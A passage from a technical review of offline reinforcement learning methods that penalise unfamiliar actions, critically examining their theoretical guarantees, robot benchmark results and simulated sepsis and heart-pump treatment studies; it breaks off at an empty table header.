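The weights in the experiments don't fit the theorem well either. With physiological rewards between −2 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ = 198 · C, so the heart-pump weights of 0.1 to 0.4 would require C to be between 0.0005 and 0.002. On the theorem's error scale of 0 to 2, the model's error in completely unfamiliar cases could then exceed ε_model, the limit for familiar cases, by at most 0.002, and there would be little need for a guardian.

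### How close does GORMPO come to the best policy?

Theorem 4.6 compares the learned policy with other policies. Its proof contains a simple inequality that holds for every policy π:

true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ · U(π) − 2 · (γ · V_max · ε_model + λ · ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ)

U(π) is the expected discounted total of π's unfamiliarity in the model, measured with the true density. Tumay and colleagues equivalently state the theorem for all policies whose total is below a chosen limit. If π stays where data are dense, U(π) is zero, and the learned policy is at least as good as π apart from estimation errors. This guarantee weakens as π relies more on unfamiliar steps. At γ = 0.99, the density term is now twice as large, so C · ε_density must be below about 0.005 to keep the term under V_max.

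In the corresponding theorem for CORMPO, by Tumay and colleagues, the extra term for the bonus can be large. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, it is 2 × 2.05 / 0.1, or about 41, while the policy falls short by only 10, with a return of 10 instead of 20. With perfect estimates, GORMPO's theorem rules out any shortfall compared with C.

### Can the density error be bounded everywhere?

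Outside the support, the true density is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Kernel estimates with bell-shaped bumps and flows with a bell-shaped base give every point a positive density, so their log-density error is infinite outside the support. The third assumption therefore fails in the region where a guardian is needed.

Assuming that every action has at least a tiny probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate has the same shape and centre but a standard deviation of 1.1. The log-densities differ by less than 0.01 at one unit from the centre, by 0.7 at three units and by 8.6 at ten, and the difference grows without limit.

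Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption, because the true density is unknown. They instead report how well the estimators fit held-out data, which is an average over ordinary cases, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst case anywhere.

The theorem does not need this assumption, because GORMPO caps its penalty. The proof uses the density error only to bound the error in the unfamiliarity score, which lies between 0 and 1. Ten units from the centre, both the true and the estimated density would normally be far below the threshold, so both scores would be close to 1 and the error of 8.6 would hardly matter. It would be enough to assume that the two scores are close on average over the steps the policy takes in the model. The errors that would still count are the ones that matter in practice, such as when the estimator places a pair above the threshold although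 its true density is well below it. CORMPO's theorem avoids the density error by assuming instead that the guardian's estimated score bounds the model's error.

The second assumption, about the model's error, is harder to repair. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will be stable, the step can look familiar to GORMPO's guardian, so u is close to zero. The assumption then requires the prediction's error to be at most ε_model. To cover such cases, ε_model would have to be as large as the model's worst mistake of this kind, and the bound multiplies ε_model by 99.

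### Harms and changes that the theorems leave out

None of the theorems rules out harm from well-documented treatments. GORMPO's bounds concern the reward. The physiological part of the heart-pump reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, so a complication that leaves these three unchanged doesn't lower that part. OGSRL's Theorem 3 covers harm inside the support, but only on average across patients and when it shows up in oxygen saturation or urine output.

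A guardian can also miss errors caused by variables absent from the data. Heart-pump patients, for example, often receive drugs or surgery that the algorithm cannot observe, as Tumay and colleagues note in the CORMPO paper. Suppose doctors lowered the pump level in many similar patients, 90 percent of whom were receiving a drug that the dataset omits. If 95 percent of patients stay stable with the drug and 50 percent without it, the records show 90.5 percent staying stable. If a policy recommends the same reduction when only half of the patients receive the drug, 72.5 percent would stay stable. The guardian would not flag the recommendation, because both the state and the action are familiar. This error belongs in the ε_model term of GORMPO's theorem, and more records of the same kind would not reduce it.

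The theorems also assume that patients respond to treatment as they did when the data were collected. If a hospital switches to a pump that moves more blood at the same setting, the old records no longer describe what that setting does. A patient's measurements and the chosen pump level may still resemble those records, so the guardian would accept the pair.

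## How much do guardians reduce extrapolation error in simulated tasks?

The theorems guarantee limits on extrapolation error only under assumptions that nobody can check in a hospital, but in a simulator researchers can measure the error directly. They can run a policy and compare its actual return with the return its Q-values predicted, or compare a dynamics model's predicted step with what happens in the simulator. Studies of guardians more often report indirect evidence that the policy got a higher return with the guardian than without it.

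### Better returns without better estimates

In the looping example, masking B reduced the error in A's value from 4.5 to 0 and raised the reward from 0 to 1 per step. CORMPO's bonus also led the policy to the right action, but it inflated A's value from 10 to 55.6. A policy only needs to rank the actions correctly, so its return can improve while its value estimates get worse.

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) shows this with two cautious algorithms, CQL and its own method, CBOP. It compares predicted with actual returns on three datasets from hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. CQL's predictions were too low by an average of 62, 143 and 80 points, and CBOP's by 56, 172 and 114. On the last two datasets, CBOP's error was larger but its policy was clearly better.

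Two studies from 2026 measure value errors directly, but neither isolates the effect of a guardian. *RoboFQE* (2026) uses recorded trajectories to estimate how well robot policies would perform. Its estimates were accurate for trained policies, whose actions the data covered. A random policy had a true return of 0 on every task, but the Q-network estimated its return at about 0.18 to 0.55 on three groups of tasks, at least as high as for some trained policies. The error also varied from task to task, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

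*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on two datasets from walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the gap between Q-values and actual returns shrank as the strength of its correction increased. The correction adjusts the Q-values themselves, so the result provides little evidence about how much flagging unfamiliar actions would help.

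Wang and colleagues come closer to answering the question with DOSER, which sorts flagged actions into promising and harmful ones. They found higher Q-values for the promising group, but these were the network's own estimates, which they did not compare with actual returns.

### What the first experiments with BCQ found

Fujimoto and colleagues did compare estimates with actual returns in 2019, when they introduced their filter, BCQ. For the unconstrained learner, they used DDPG, a standard off-policy method for continuous actions. They trained it on three kinds of dataset from the hopping robot:

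- The "final buffer" dataset held everything that another DDPG learner had recorded over a million steps. Strong random noise in its actions made the data varied.
- In the "concurrent" setting, one learner collected data with milder noise, and a second learner trained on the same records at the same time.
- The "imitation" dataset held a million steps from a trained expert.

In all three cases, DDPG did much worse than the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Expert data did not help, because the learner overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken and soon chose them. Varied data did not solve the problem either, since the estimates were also highly unstable on the final buffer.

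BCQ's value estimates stayed stable on all three datasets, and its policy matched or outperformed the one that had collected the data. Its advantage was clearest on a fourth dataset of 100,000 steps, where it strongly outperformed an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Plain imitation did best on clean expert data, as expected.

This evidence is direct but limited. Fujimoto and colleagues graph the estimates and actual returns but do not report the size of the remaining error. Unlike DDPG, BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which reduces overestimation even without a filter on actions. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

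For discrete actions, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that the algorithms with the best Atari scores also had stable value estimates. CQL's results on hopper illustrate that stable estimates can still be inaccurate.

### Does a high novelty score mean a large model error?

A guardian that supervises a dynamics model should flag the steps that the model predicts badly. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether several ensemble-based scores do this. They trained policies inside a learned model without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. Then they loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

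The table gives the rank correlation between score and error. A value of 1 means higher scores always go with larger errors, and 0 means no relation. The "other data" columns come from an easier test on real records that a different policy collected.

| Score | Halfcheetah, other data | Halfcheetah, imagined steps | Hopper, other data | Hopper, imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall spread of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
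| Largest gap between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first three scores are informative about model error. For halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, they become less reliable when the policy exploits the model, which is when a guardian matters most. The fourth score is almost useless there, although it comes from the same kind of ensemble.

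Lu and colleagues also found that the successful scores tracked model error more closely than they tracked distance from the data. Some steps far from the data received low scores, whereas a density guardian would flag such steps even if the model predicted them well.

Tumay and colleagues did not run a test like this for GORMPO's density scores because they considered a controlled experiment on model rollouts too difficult. They tested the detectors on noisy copies of recorded data instead, so their detection results do not show whether GORMPO penalises the steps its model gets wrong. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the guardian can find the errors, not that the final policy avoids them.

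### GORMPO on thinned-out datasets

Tumay and colleagues tested GORMPO on three simulated robots from D4RL: halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. They used the "medium-expert" datasets, which mix records from a partly trained policy and an expert. To imitate sparse medical data, they labeled a region of each dataset unsafe, based on reward and action size, and randomly deleted 40 to 48 percent of the records in that region. This removed 27.5 percent of all records for halfcheetah, 22 percent for hopper and 27 percent for walker2d.

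The guardian was added to two existing methods, MBPO and MOBILE. MBPO trains a policy on short rollouts from a learned model and has no penalty for unfamiliar steps. MOBILE uses an ensemble of learned models and already lowers Q-values where the models disagree. The table shows average scores over three training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Task and base method | No guardian | VAE | RealNVP | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
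|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, MBPO | 63.7 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 80.3 |
| Halfcheetah, MOBILE | 104.0 | 106.0 | 104.6 | 103.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, MBPO | 4.8 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, MOBILE | 95.2 | 113.0 | 95.5 | 113.0 | 112.9 |
| Walker2d, MBPO | 3.2 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Walker2d, MOBILE | 116.0 | 117.0 | 118.0 | 117.0 | 49.2 |

The fifth estimator, KDE, scored 95.2 on hopper and 117.0 on walker2d with MOBILE, and below 10 on both with MBPO.

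Guardians helped most clearly on halfcheetah with MBPO, where all four density estimators in the table raised the average score by at least 16 points. With MOBILE, which already has a penalty, the same guardians changed the halfcheetah score by at most 2 points. The base method mattered far more than the density estimator. No guardian brought MBPO above 15 on hopper or walker2d, while MOBILE scored at least 95 on both without one.

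The large gain on hopper with MOBILE is less convincing than it looks. MOBILE alone averaged 95.2 with a standard deviation of 24.5, the KDE guardian averaged 95.2 with 30.0, and the RealNVP guardian averaged 95.5 with 29.8. These results could each reflect two good runs and one partial failure. For example, scores of 113, 113 and 60 average about 95, with a standard deviation of 25 or 31, depending on the formula. The other three guardians had no failures.

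That would make three failures in 18 runs. If every run had a one-in-six chance of failing, with or without a guardian, 58 percent of three-run groups would contain no failure. Here, three of the six groups contained none. The guardians may have prevented failures, but chance alone could easily produce this pattern.

The neural ODE's result on walker2d is harder to dismiss, because it lowered the average from 116.0 to 49.2. The standard deviation was 40.7, which would fit one good run and two that mostly failed. Tumay and colleagues link this to a penalty that fluctuated during training and to uncertainty about when an episode ends. Episodes in walker2d and hopper end when the robot falls, while every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. Whatever the cause, a guardian can greatly worsen a policy that would have worked well without it.

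### How sparse were the sparse datasets?

The deletion percentages imply that the "unsafe" regions originally held 55 to 67 percent of each dataset and still held 40 to 55 percent of what remained after the deletions. Random deletion also thins a region evenly, without leaving holes. The data-collecting process would still take the same actions, so support, as defined here, did not change.

The missing records seem to have had little effect on MOBILE's scores. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists its scores on the full datasets as 108.2 for halfcheetah, 112.6 for hopper and 115.2 for walker2d. On the thinned datasets, it scored 104.0, 95.2 and 116.0, respectively. A single bad run could account for the drop on hopper.

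The study therefore tests whether a density penalty helps on moderately reduced data, but not whether it helps in the situation that motivated the method, where doctors have almost never tried a low pump level on an unstable patient. The researchers could have tested this by deleting every record in part of the state-action space and checking whether the policy chose actions there.

### Does better detection lead to better policies?

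Tumay and colleagues conclude that estimators that are better at detecting out-of-distribution data generally also produce better guarded policies. In their tests on noisy copies of the data, the VAE was the best detector for halfcheetah and RealNVP was the best for walker2d, and each also produced the best guarded policy on that task. They report a similar match on their heart-pump data.

On hopper, however, better detection did not go with higher scores. RealNVP was the best detector but scored only 95.5 with MOBILE, while the diffusion model, which was the worst at separating ordinary from altered cases, scored 113.0. The diffusion model also had the highest score with MBPO.

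The pattern across the three robots is weak evidence either way. With five estimators, the best detector would also produce the best policy for at least two of the three robots about 10 percent of the time by chance, even if the two were unrelated. Some of the score differences are also tiny. On walker2d with MOBILE, RealNVP scored 118.0 and three other estimators scored 117.0, while scores varied by several points between runs.

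Tumay and colleagues attribute the hopper result to the diffusion model's saturated penalty, arguing that such pessimism helps where the dynamics are uncertain. But as noted earlier, an almost constant penalty cannot steer a policy towards familiar actions, and three of their other results also count against this explanation.

With MOBILE, the VAE and the neural ODE did as well as diffusion on hopper, so the diffusion model's unusual likelihoods were not needed for a high score. With MBPO, the penalty weight for diffusion on hopper was only 0.05. The penalty added little pessimism because it took at most 0.05 from each step, while rewards in the thinned region ranged from about 0.5 to 3.9. The difference in MBPO scores, 14.1 for diffusion against 10.0 for RealNVP, is also small compared with standard deviations of about 9.

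The third result comes from the complete "medium" datasets, which contain only records from a partly trained policy. On hopper, MOBILE scored 93.6 with the diffusion guardian, compared with 107.0 in MOBILE's original paper. The VAE scored 104.0 on the same data. If pessimism from diffusion generally helped on hopper, it should have helped here too.

Random variation between runs is a simpler explanation for the hopper results. A direct test would be to replace the diffusion score with a constant penalty of the same average size and train many more policies. If the constant penalty worked equally well, the detector would not be contributing anything.

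### When a perfect model makes things worse

Model-based guardians rest on the idea that policies fail because they exploit errors in the dynamics model. Sims and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which removed the errors, and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The ensemble's predictions then no longer differed, so MOBILE's penalty fell to zero, as would any other penalty based on the model's uncertainty.

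| Medium-expert dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The short rollouts were the cause. Suppose recorded positions on a line run from 0 to 2, each step moves the agent by at most 1, and rollouts last five steps. The agent can reach positions between 6 and 7 only on the last step. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states. Training uses their Q-values to value the step before, but never corrects them, because no rollout continues from there. The agent then learns to head for whichever of these positions has the highest uncorrected Q-value.

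Two experiments provide direct evidence that edge-of-reach states cause the value errors. In walker2d, Q-values grew exponentially even though the learned model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. Only rewards of around 100 million would have explained such Q-values. In a small navigation task with perfect dynamics, the Q-values also exploded, and the policy ignored the reward. Inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states during training, solved the problem.

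RAVL trains an ensemble of Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate in the backup. The estimates differ most for states the networks have never been trained on, so RAVL lowers the values of edge-of-reach states even when the dynamics model is perfect.

On the two other halfcheetah datasets, MOBILE scored about the same with true dynamics as with a learned model. Where scores collapsed, however, the uncertainty penalty must have done more than correct model errors. Sims and colleagues found that such penalties tend to be high where RAVL's Q-networks disagree. They conclude that existing penalties help largely by accident, because both model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states are more common far from the data.

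A density guardian would not switch off in this way, since its score depends on the data rather than on disagreement between models. But GORMPO's penalty may be too small to offset errors in the value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, overestimating the last state's value by 100 raises the first state's estimated value by about 95. GORMPO's largest penalty weight in the MBPO experiments was 0.8, so its penalties could lower that estimate by at most 3.9 over five steps.

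This could explain why the guardian did so little for MBPO on hopper and walker2d. MBPO's scores of 63.7, 4.8 and 3.2 on the three robots follow the same pattern as MOBILE's with true dynamics. Tumay and colleagues instead blame accumulating model errors and wrong predictions of when the robot falls. They chose rollout lengths that kept Q-values stable in training, so the Q-values are less likely to have exploded outright. Running GORMPO with the true dynamics would help separate the two explanations.

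### Longer rollouts instead of a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by making rollouts much longer. Over 256 steps, only about 8 percent of an error in the final state's estimated value carries back to the first state. The paper's method, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when disagreement within an ensemble exceeds a threshold, but does not penalise the policy for that disagreement.

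This is a guardian whose only consequence is to end the rollout, and making it stricter greatly lowered the average score on 12 D4RL datasets:

| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.1 |
| 99.9th | 69.6 |
| 99th | 45.1 |
| 90th | 22.5 |

When the stricter settings failed, estimated Q-values were far above the returns the policies achieved. Stopping a rollout early avoids unreliable predictions but makes the result depend more on the value of the last state, which may be a pure guess. MOReL's halt state avoids this trade-off because it has a fixed low value.

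Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. Small penalties left the average score almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. On one hopper dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts can therefore replace a penalty on many tasks, but not all. These scores depend on tuning, since Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the real simulator.

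### How much testing did the good scores require?

Most of these benchmark scores come from methods whose designers could try several settings in the simulator and keep the best. A hospital could not test six penalty weights on patients. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) measured how ten algorithms perform when such testing is limited.

For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then repeatedly drew eight of these policies and used a selection procedure to test them one episode at a time. After each episode, they recorded the true average score of the policy that looked best so far. An algorithm does well in this comparison if the procedure finds a good policy after few tests.

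No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from logged actions, was best on five of them for at least some number of allowed tests, and implicit Q-learning on four. On tasks other than walking and running, which included mazes and a robot hand, the three model-based methods (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat plain imitation of the data, however many tests they were allowed.

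Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that suit only the walking and running tasks the methods were designed for. They also kept MOPO's dynamics model but replaced its policy-training algorithm with ReBRAC. This combination beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on three. As with GORMPO's two base methods, much of the result depended on the learning algorithm used with the guardian.

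A small number of tests can also mislead. On hopper, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. When each policy was tested only once, one of these could score highest because of a lucky episode. The chance of choosing one of them rose at first as more policies were tested.

Tumay and colleagues tested each of GORMPO's penalty weights over 100 episodes, which reduces this kind of luck. They tried as many settings for MOBILE's penalty as for GORMPO's, while MBPO has no penalty to tune. Since GORMPO's results changed little with the weight, tuning is unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gain on halfcheetah.

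But they chose each weight from a single training run. A hundred episodes give a precise score for one trained policy, but they don't measure how often another run with the same weight would fail. On hopper and walker2d, where results varied most between runs, this method could pick a weight just because it had a lucky run.

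## What do the medical studies show?

Researchers cannot try out a policy on intensive care patients as they can on a simulated robot, so OGSRL, CORMPO, GORMPO and MedGym all used simulated patients built from clinical records. In these simulations, guarded policies for sepsis and heart pumps scored better than clinicians. It is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from the guardian, and whether real patients would benefit.

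### Sepsis: higher rewards, mixed mortality

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a hospital database, using 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. Every four hours, the policy chose a volume of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward was 1/SOFA, where SOFA is a score from 0 to 24 that rises as any of six organ systems worsens.

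The researchers evaluated each policy by starting from a real test patient's state and simulating the rest of the stay with a nearest-neighbour model. This model predicts each next state from similar recorded cases, as does the simulator that OGSRL trains in.

The OGSRL study compared four algorithms, each trained with and without the guardian. CQL and a medical variant of it, CCQL, learned directly from the records. TRPO and CPO learned inside a nearest-neighbour simulator, and CPO was also constrained by the limits on oxygen saturation and urine output. CPO with the guardian is the full OGSRL method.

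| Policy | Mean reward | Estimated mortality | Decisions matching the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | 6.32% | – |
| CQL | 93.3 | 4.86% | 78.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 110.3 | 5.53% | 90.9% |
| CCQL | 87.6 | 4.81% | 82.7% |
| CCQL with guardian | 108.4 | 5.17% | 82.7% |
| TRPO | 7.4 | No estimate | About 0% |
| TRPO with guardian | 112.3 | 2.32% | 57.1% |
| CPO | 7.7 | No estimate | About 0% |
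| CPO with guardian | 111.0 | 1.38% | 54.9% |

The rewards come from the first of five training runs, and the other figures are averages over all five. The rewards barely changed between runs, with every guarded policy scoring between 106 and 113 each time.

The guardian raised the reward of all four algorithms. Guarded CPO also had the lowest estimated mortality, 78 percent below the clinicians' figure. But the guardian increased estimated mortality by 0.67 percentage points for CQL and 0.36 for CCQL. These increases are between two and three times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance but probably aren't. Yan and colleagues state in their appendix that the guarded versions did better on all measures, which is not true of mortality.

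Reward predicts mortality poorly here. Guarded CQL and guarded CPO have almost the same reward, but guarded CQL's estimated mortality is four times as high. The reward formula may partly explain this. Lowering a patient's SOFA score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while lowering it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. A policy can therefore earn a high average reward by helping patients who are nearly well while doing little for those most likely to die.

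The reward totals are also puzzlingly large. A simulated stay has 20 steps, so if every SOFA score is at least 1, the total of 1/SOFA cannot exceed 20. Either the totals use another scale, or steps with a score of 0, for which 1/SOFA is undefined, received some large value. In the second case, the average would mostly reflect how often simulated patients reached a score of 0. The 51 percent gain over clinicians therefore cannot be converted into SOFA points.

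The results for the two medical limits, oxygen saturation and urine output, are also mixed. Compared with clinicians, guarded CQL reduced the number of states with low oxygen saturation by 59.4 percent, guarded CPO by 49.8 percent and guarded CCQL by 28.8 percent. Guarded TRPO and guarded CPO reduced states with low urine output by 19.0 and 19.6 percent. CQL and CCQL made low urine output more common than under clinicians, with or without the guardian. Yan and colleagues suggest that these algorithms have trouble with the delayed effect of fluids on urine output.

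### The unguarded policies were unusually bad

In the sepsis study, TRPO and CPO gained the most, with rewards rising from about 7 to more than 110. However, these policies had not failed in the way a guardian is meant to prevent, so their gains are not good evidence that a guardian prevents such failures.

A policy that exploits a simulator's errors should score well in that simulator and badly in reality. The TRPO and CPO policies were trained in a nearest-neighbour simulator, and Yan and colleagues evaluated them in another model of the same type, built from largely the same patients. If the policies had exploited the first simulator's errors, they should have scored well in the second too. They earned only a tenth of the clinicians' reward, so it is more likely that training itself failed.

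The average change in fluid volume from one step to the next was also about 258 times as large under unguarded TRPO as under clinicians, and about 76 times as large under unguarded CPO. Such changes require doses far beyond any in the records. At those doses, the simulator may keep returning the same few extreme cases whatever the policy does, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. A penalty for unfamiliar actions would bring the policy back to doses where its choices change what the simulator returns.

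A fixed cap at the highest recorded dose might have had much of the same effect. Without that comparison, the results show that these algorithms needed some limit on their doses, but not that the limit had to be a guardian.

Another of the study's measures, the "appropriate intensification rate", favours erratic treatment. It is the share of states with low oxygen or low urine output in which the policy increases treatment. Unguarded CPO had the highest rate, 49.6 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for guarded CPO. But a policy that raises and lowers doses at random would also increase treatment about half the time.

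The oxygen results cast more serious doubt on the simulator. In simulation, unguarded CPO had fewer low-oxygen states than clinicians, despite its impossible fluid changes. If the simulator can make such a policy look safer than clinicians, its results for less extreme policies need independent support.

### Heart pumps: the guardian or the reward?

For CORMPO, Tumay and colleagues used records of 379 heart-pump patients, averaging 65.5 hours per record. The policy chose one of eight pump levels every hour. To score it, they trained a neural network, called a digital twin, to predict how a patient responds to a pump level. They ran each policy for 1,000 simulated six-hour episodes and averaged the results over five training runs. They scored the clinicians by replaying the recorded pump levels in the same twin.

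The measure of large pump changes adds up changes of more than two levels at once, so lower is better. The weaning score rises when the policy lowers a stable patient's pump level and falls when the policy raises that level.

| Policy | Physiological reward | Large pump changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
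| MBPO (no guardian) | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO (uncertainty penalty) | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR (lowers values of unsupported actions) | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO with KDE | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| CORMPO with RealNVP | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.155 |

CORMPO with the kernel density guardian earned a reward 23 percent higher than the clinicians' and made large changes in fewer than one in 100 episodes. Its weaning score corresponds to lowering the pump setting by about one level over six stable hours. The imitation policy lowered the setting faster, but its patients were less stable.

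CORMPO differs from MBPO in two ways: it has a guardian and a modified reward. For the real patients, Tumay and colleagues gave the penalty for large pump changes a weight of 1 and the guardian a weight of 0.005. At that weight, an action whose log-density is 10 below the threshold loses 0.05 of reward, on a scale 4 points wide. One would expect the direct penalty to make large changes rare, so their near absence is little evidence of the guardian's effect.

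The best evidence for the guardian alone comes from synthetic patients. Tumay and colleagues generated 5,000 six-hour trajectories with the digital twin, added random noise to 80 percent of the steps, and trained CORMPO with both reward modifications switched off. It scored 1.223, 15 percent higher than MBPO's 1.064. This suggests that a density guardian can help on noisy medical data, at least when the twin describes the patients exactly.

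CORMPO scored 1.224 on the version without noise, only slightly better than with noise, and the paper also presents this as evidence of robustness. But the run without noise used both reward modifications and a guardian weight of 0.005 instead of 0.08. The comparison therefore shows that CORMPO can do well on noisy data after retuning, but it doesn't show that noise would leave the method unaffected if its settings stayed the same.

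On the real records, replacing KDE with RealNVP lowered the reward from 0.687 to 0.516, below the clinicians' score. The benefit therefore depends on the detector and how well its scores suit the penalty. Tumay and colleagues call for more work on calibrating CORMPO to different density estimators.

The researchers also chose the weights by testing policies in the digital twin, which also produced the final scores. They looked for the version with the highest reward that also beat the baselines on the other two measures. Some of CORMPO's lead may therefore come from choosing settings that happened to suit the twin. Even the chosen policy sometimes behaved strangely. In one simulated episode, it raised the pump by five levels at once, and the patient's predicted blood pressure and pulsatility still fell to the critical limit.

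Tumay and colleagues designed their own clinical measures from existing guidance and planned to have intensive care doctors review them. Abiomed, which makes the pumps, helped fund the study and employed one of its authors.

### A good reward without weaning

The GORMPO paper compares several guarded methods on heart-pump data. Over ten training runs, no method did best on reward, weaning and smooth pump changes at once. OGSRL's guarded TRPO had a high reward but did little to wean patients off the pump, which is the purpose of the treatment.

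MOBILE, the method from the robot experiments that penalises disagreement between models, shows how this can happen. Its reward of 0.589 was close to the clinicians' score in the CORMPO study, but its weaning score was −0.434, meaning it raised the pump level of stable patients more often than it lowered it. More support can keep blood pressure up, so a policy can earn a good physiological reward by leaving the patient on the pump. A guardian is unlikely to penalise this, because stable patients with ample pump support are common in the records.

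In a separate comparison over five runs, Tumay and colleagues report that GORMPO with RealNVP beat the other offline methods by 17 percent on reward and 13 percent on weaning. SPOT, which uses a VAE to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, made the smoothest pump changes. The neural ODE was the best detector on noisy copies of the data and produced the second-best policy.

According to the paper, GORMPO with a VAE or a diffusion model also made smaller pump changes than MBPO alone. Because both guardians' penalties stayed at zero, chance or some other difference in the training must explain the improvement. The same factors may account for part of the gains of the guardians that did work, which makes those gains harder to credit to better detection.

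### Checking a policy that nobody has followed

Researchers must compare the guarded policy with an unguarded one to measure what a guardian contributes. The unguarded policy takes more unfamiliar actions, and the records contain few or no outcomes for those actions, so the predictions of a model learned from the same records are guesses there. The model may estimate the guarded policy's results fairly well, but the estimated difference between the two policies still depends on those guesses.

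If a policy gives twice the highest recorded dose of a vasopressor, a nearest-neighbour model predicts the outcome from patients who received the highest recorded dose, because they are the closest cases. The prediction is the same whether doubling the dose is harmless or deadly. The error can favour either this policy or the one it is compared with, depending on how those patients fared.

The digital twin has a related weakness. Its average prediction error was about 50 percent higher when the pump level changed (7.47) than when it stayed constant (4.90), and the changes are what matter for weaning. Tumay and colleagues also mention that the model learns to "cheat" by copying heartbeats from the patient's recent readings. A model that does this will tend to predict that a stable patient will stay stable after the pump level drops.

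The researchers tested the twin by replaying the clinicians' own decisions and comparing the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. The twin mostly overestimated the reward, by up to 60 percent, and the gap grew over longer periods. They scored both the clinicians and CORMPO in this twin, so an equal error for both would not change the ranking. But CORMPO's lead is only 23 percent, so it could disappear if the twin overestimated CORMPO's reward moderately more than the clinicians'.

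The 13 features that describe simulated patients in the sepsis study do not include blood pressure, although doctors give vasopressors mainly to raise it. Without blood pressure data, the simulator cannot separate the effect of a vasopressor from the reason for giving it. The guardian cannot detect this gap, just as it could not detect the unrecorded drug in the heart-pump example.

Other forms of off-policy evaluation avoid simulating patients but run into the same lack of data. Importance sampling uses the recorded outcomes of patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. For each decision, it multiplies the patient's weight by

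probability of the action under the policy / probability of the action under the clinicians

Suppose a policy always chooses a pump level that clinicians chose 10 percent of the time. Each matching decision multiplies a patient's weight by 10. If the choices are independent, only one patient in a million matches for six hours in a row, and that patient has a weight of a million. Among 379 patients, almost certainly none would match. Researchers would also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities, as with SPIBB.

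If matches in the sepsis study were independent across 18 decisions, guarded CQL would agree with the clinicians throughout about 18 percent of stays, or roughly 680 of the 3,785 in the test set. For guarded CPO, the expected number is below one. Real matches cluster within patients, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, guarded CPO has the best mortality estimate of the guarded policies and the least evidence in the records to confirm it.

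Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's value by applying the Bellman backup to the actions the policy would take, which reintroduces extrapolation error. Doubly robust methods combine a learned value estimate with importance weights, but those weights are still unstable. Tumay and colleagues therefore reject all three approaches and rely on the digital twin. Their criticism is sound, but the twin also extrapolates from limited data, and its errors are harder to notice than an extremely large importance weight.

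### Simulated patients with a known answer

MedGym tests policies in simulators that it treats as the real patients. Wang and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote OGSRL, built each simulator by fitting a simple physiological equation and a neural network to one sepsis patient's records. They used the simulators to generate treatment data, trained offline algorithms on these data, and tested the resulting policies in the simulators of 10 held-out patients. Each score is exact for the simulated patient, even when the policy takes unfamiliar actions.

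The behaviour policy had learned by trial and error in each patient's own simulator. It generated five 96-hour stays per patient, each with 20 decisions and small random changes to the doses. The offline algorithms were DQN (ordinary Q-learning with a neural network), CQL, and guarded CQL with a simplified detector. The table gives the average SOFA score (lower is better) at the end of the stay.

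| Training data | DQN | CQL | Guarded CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
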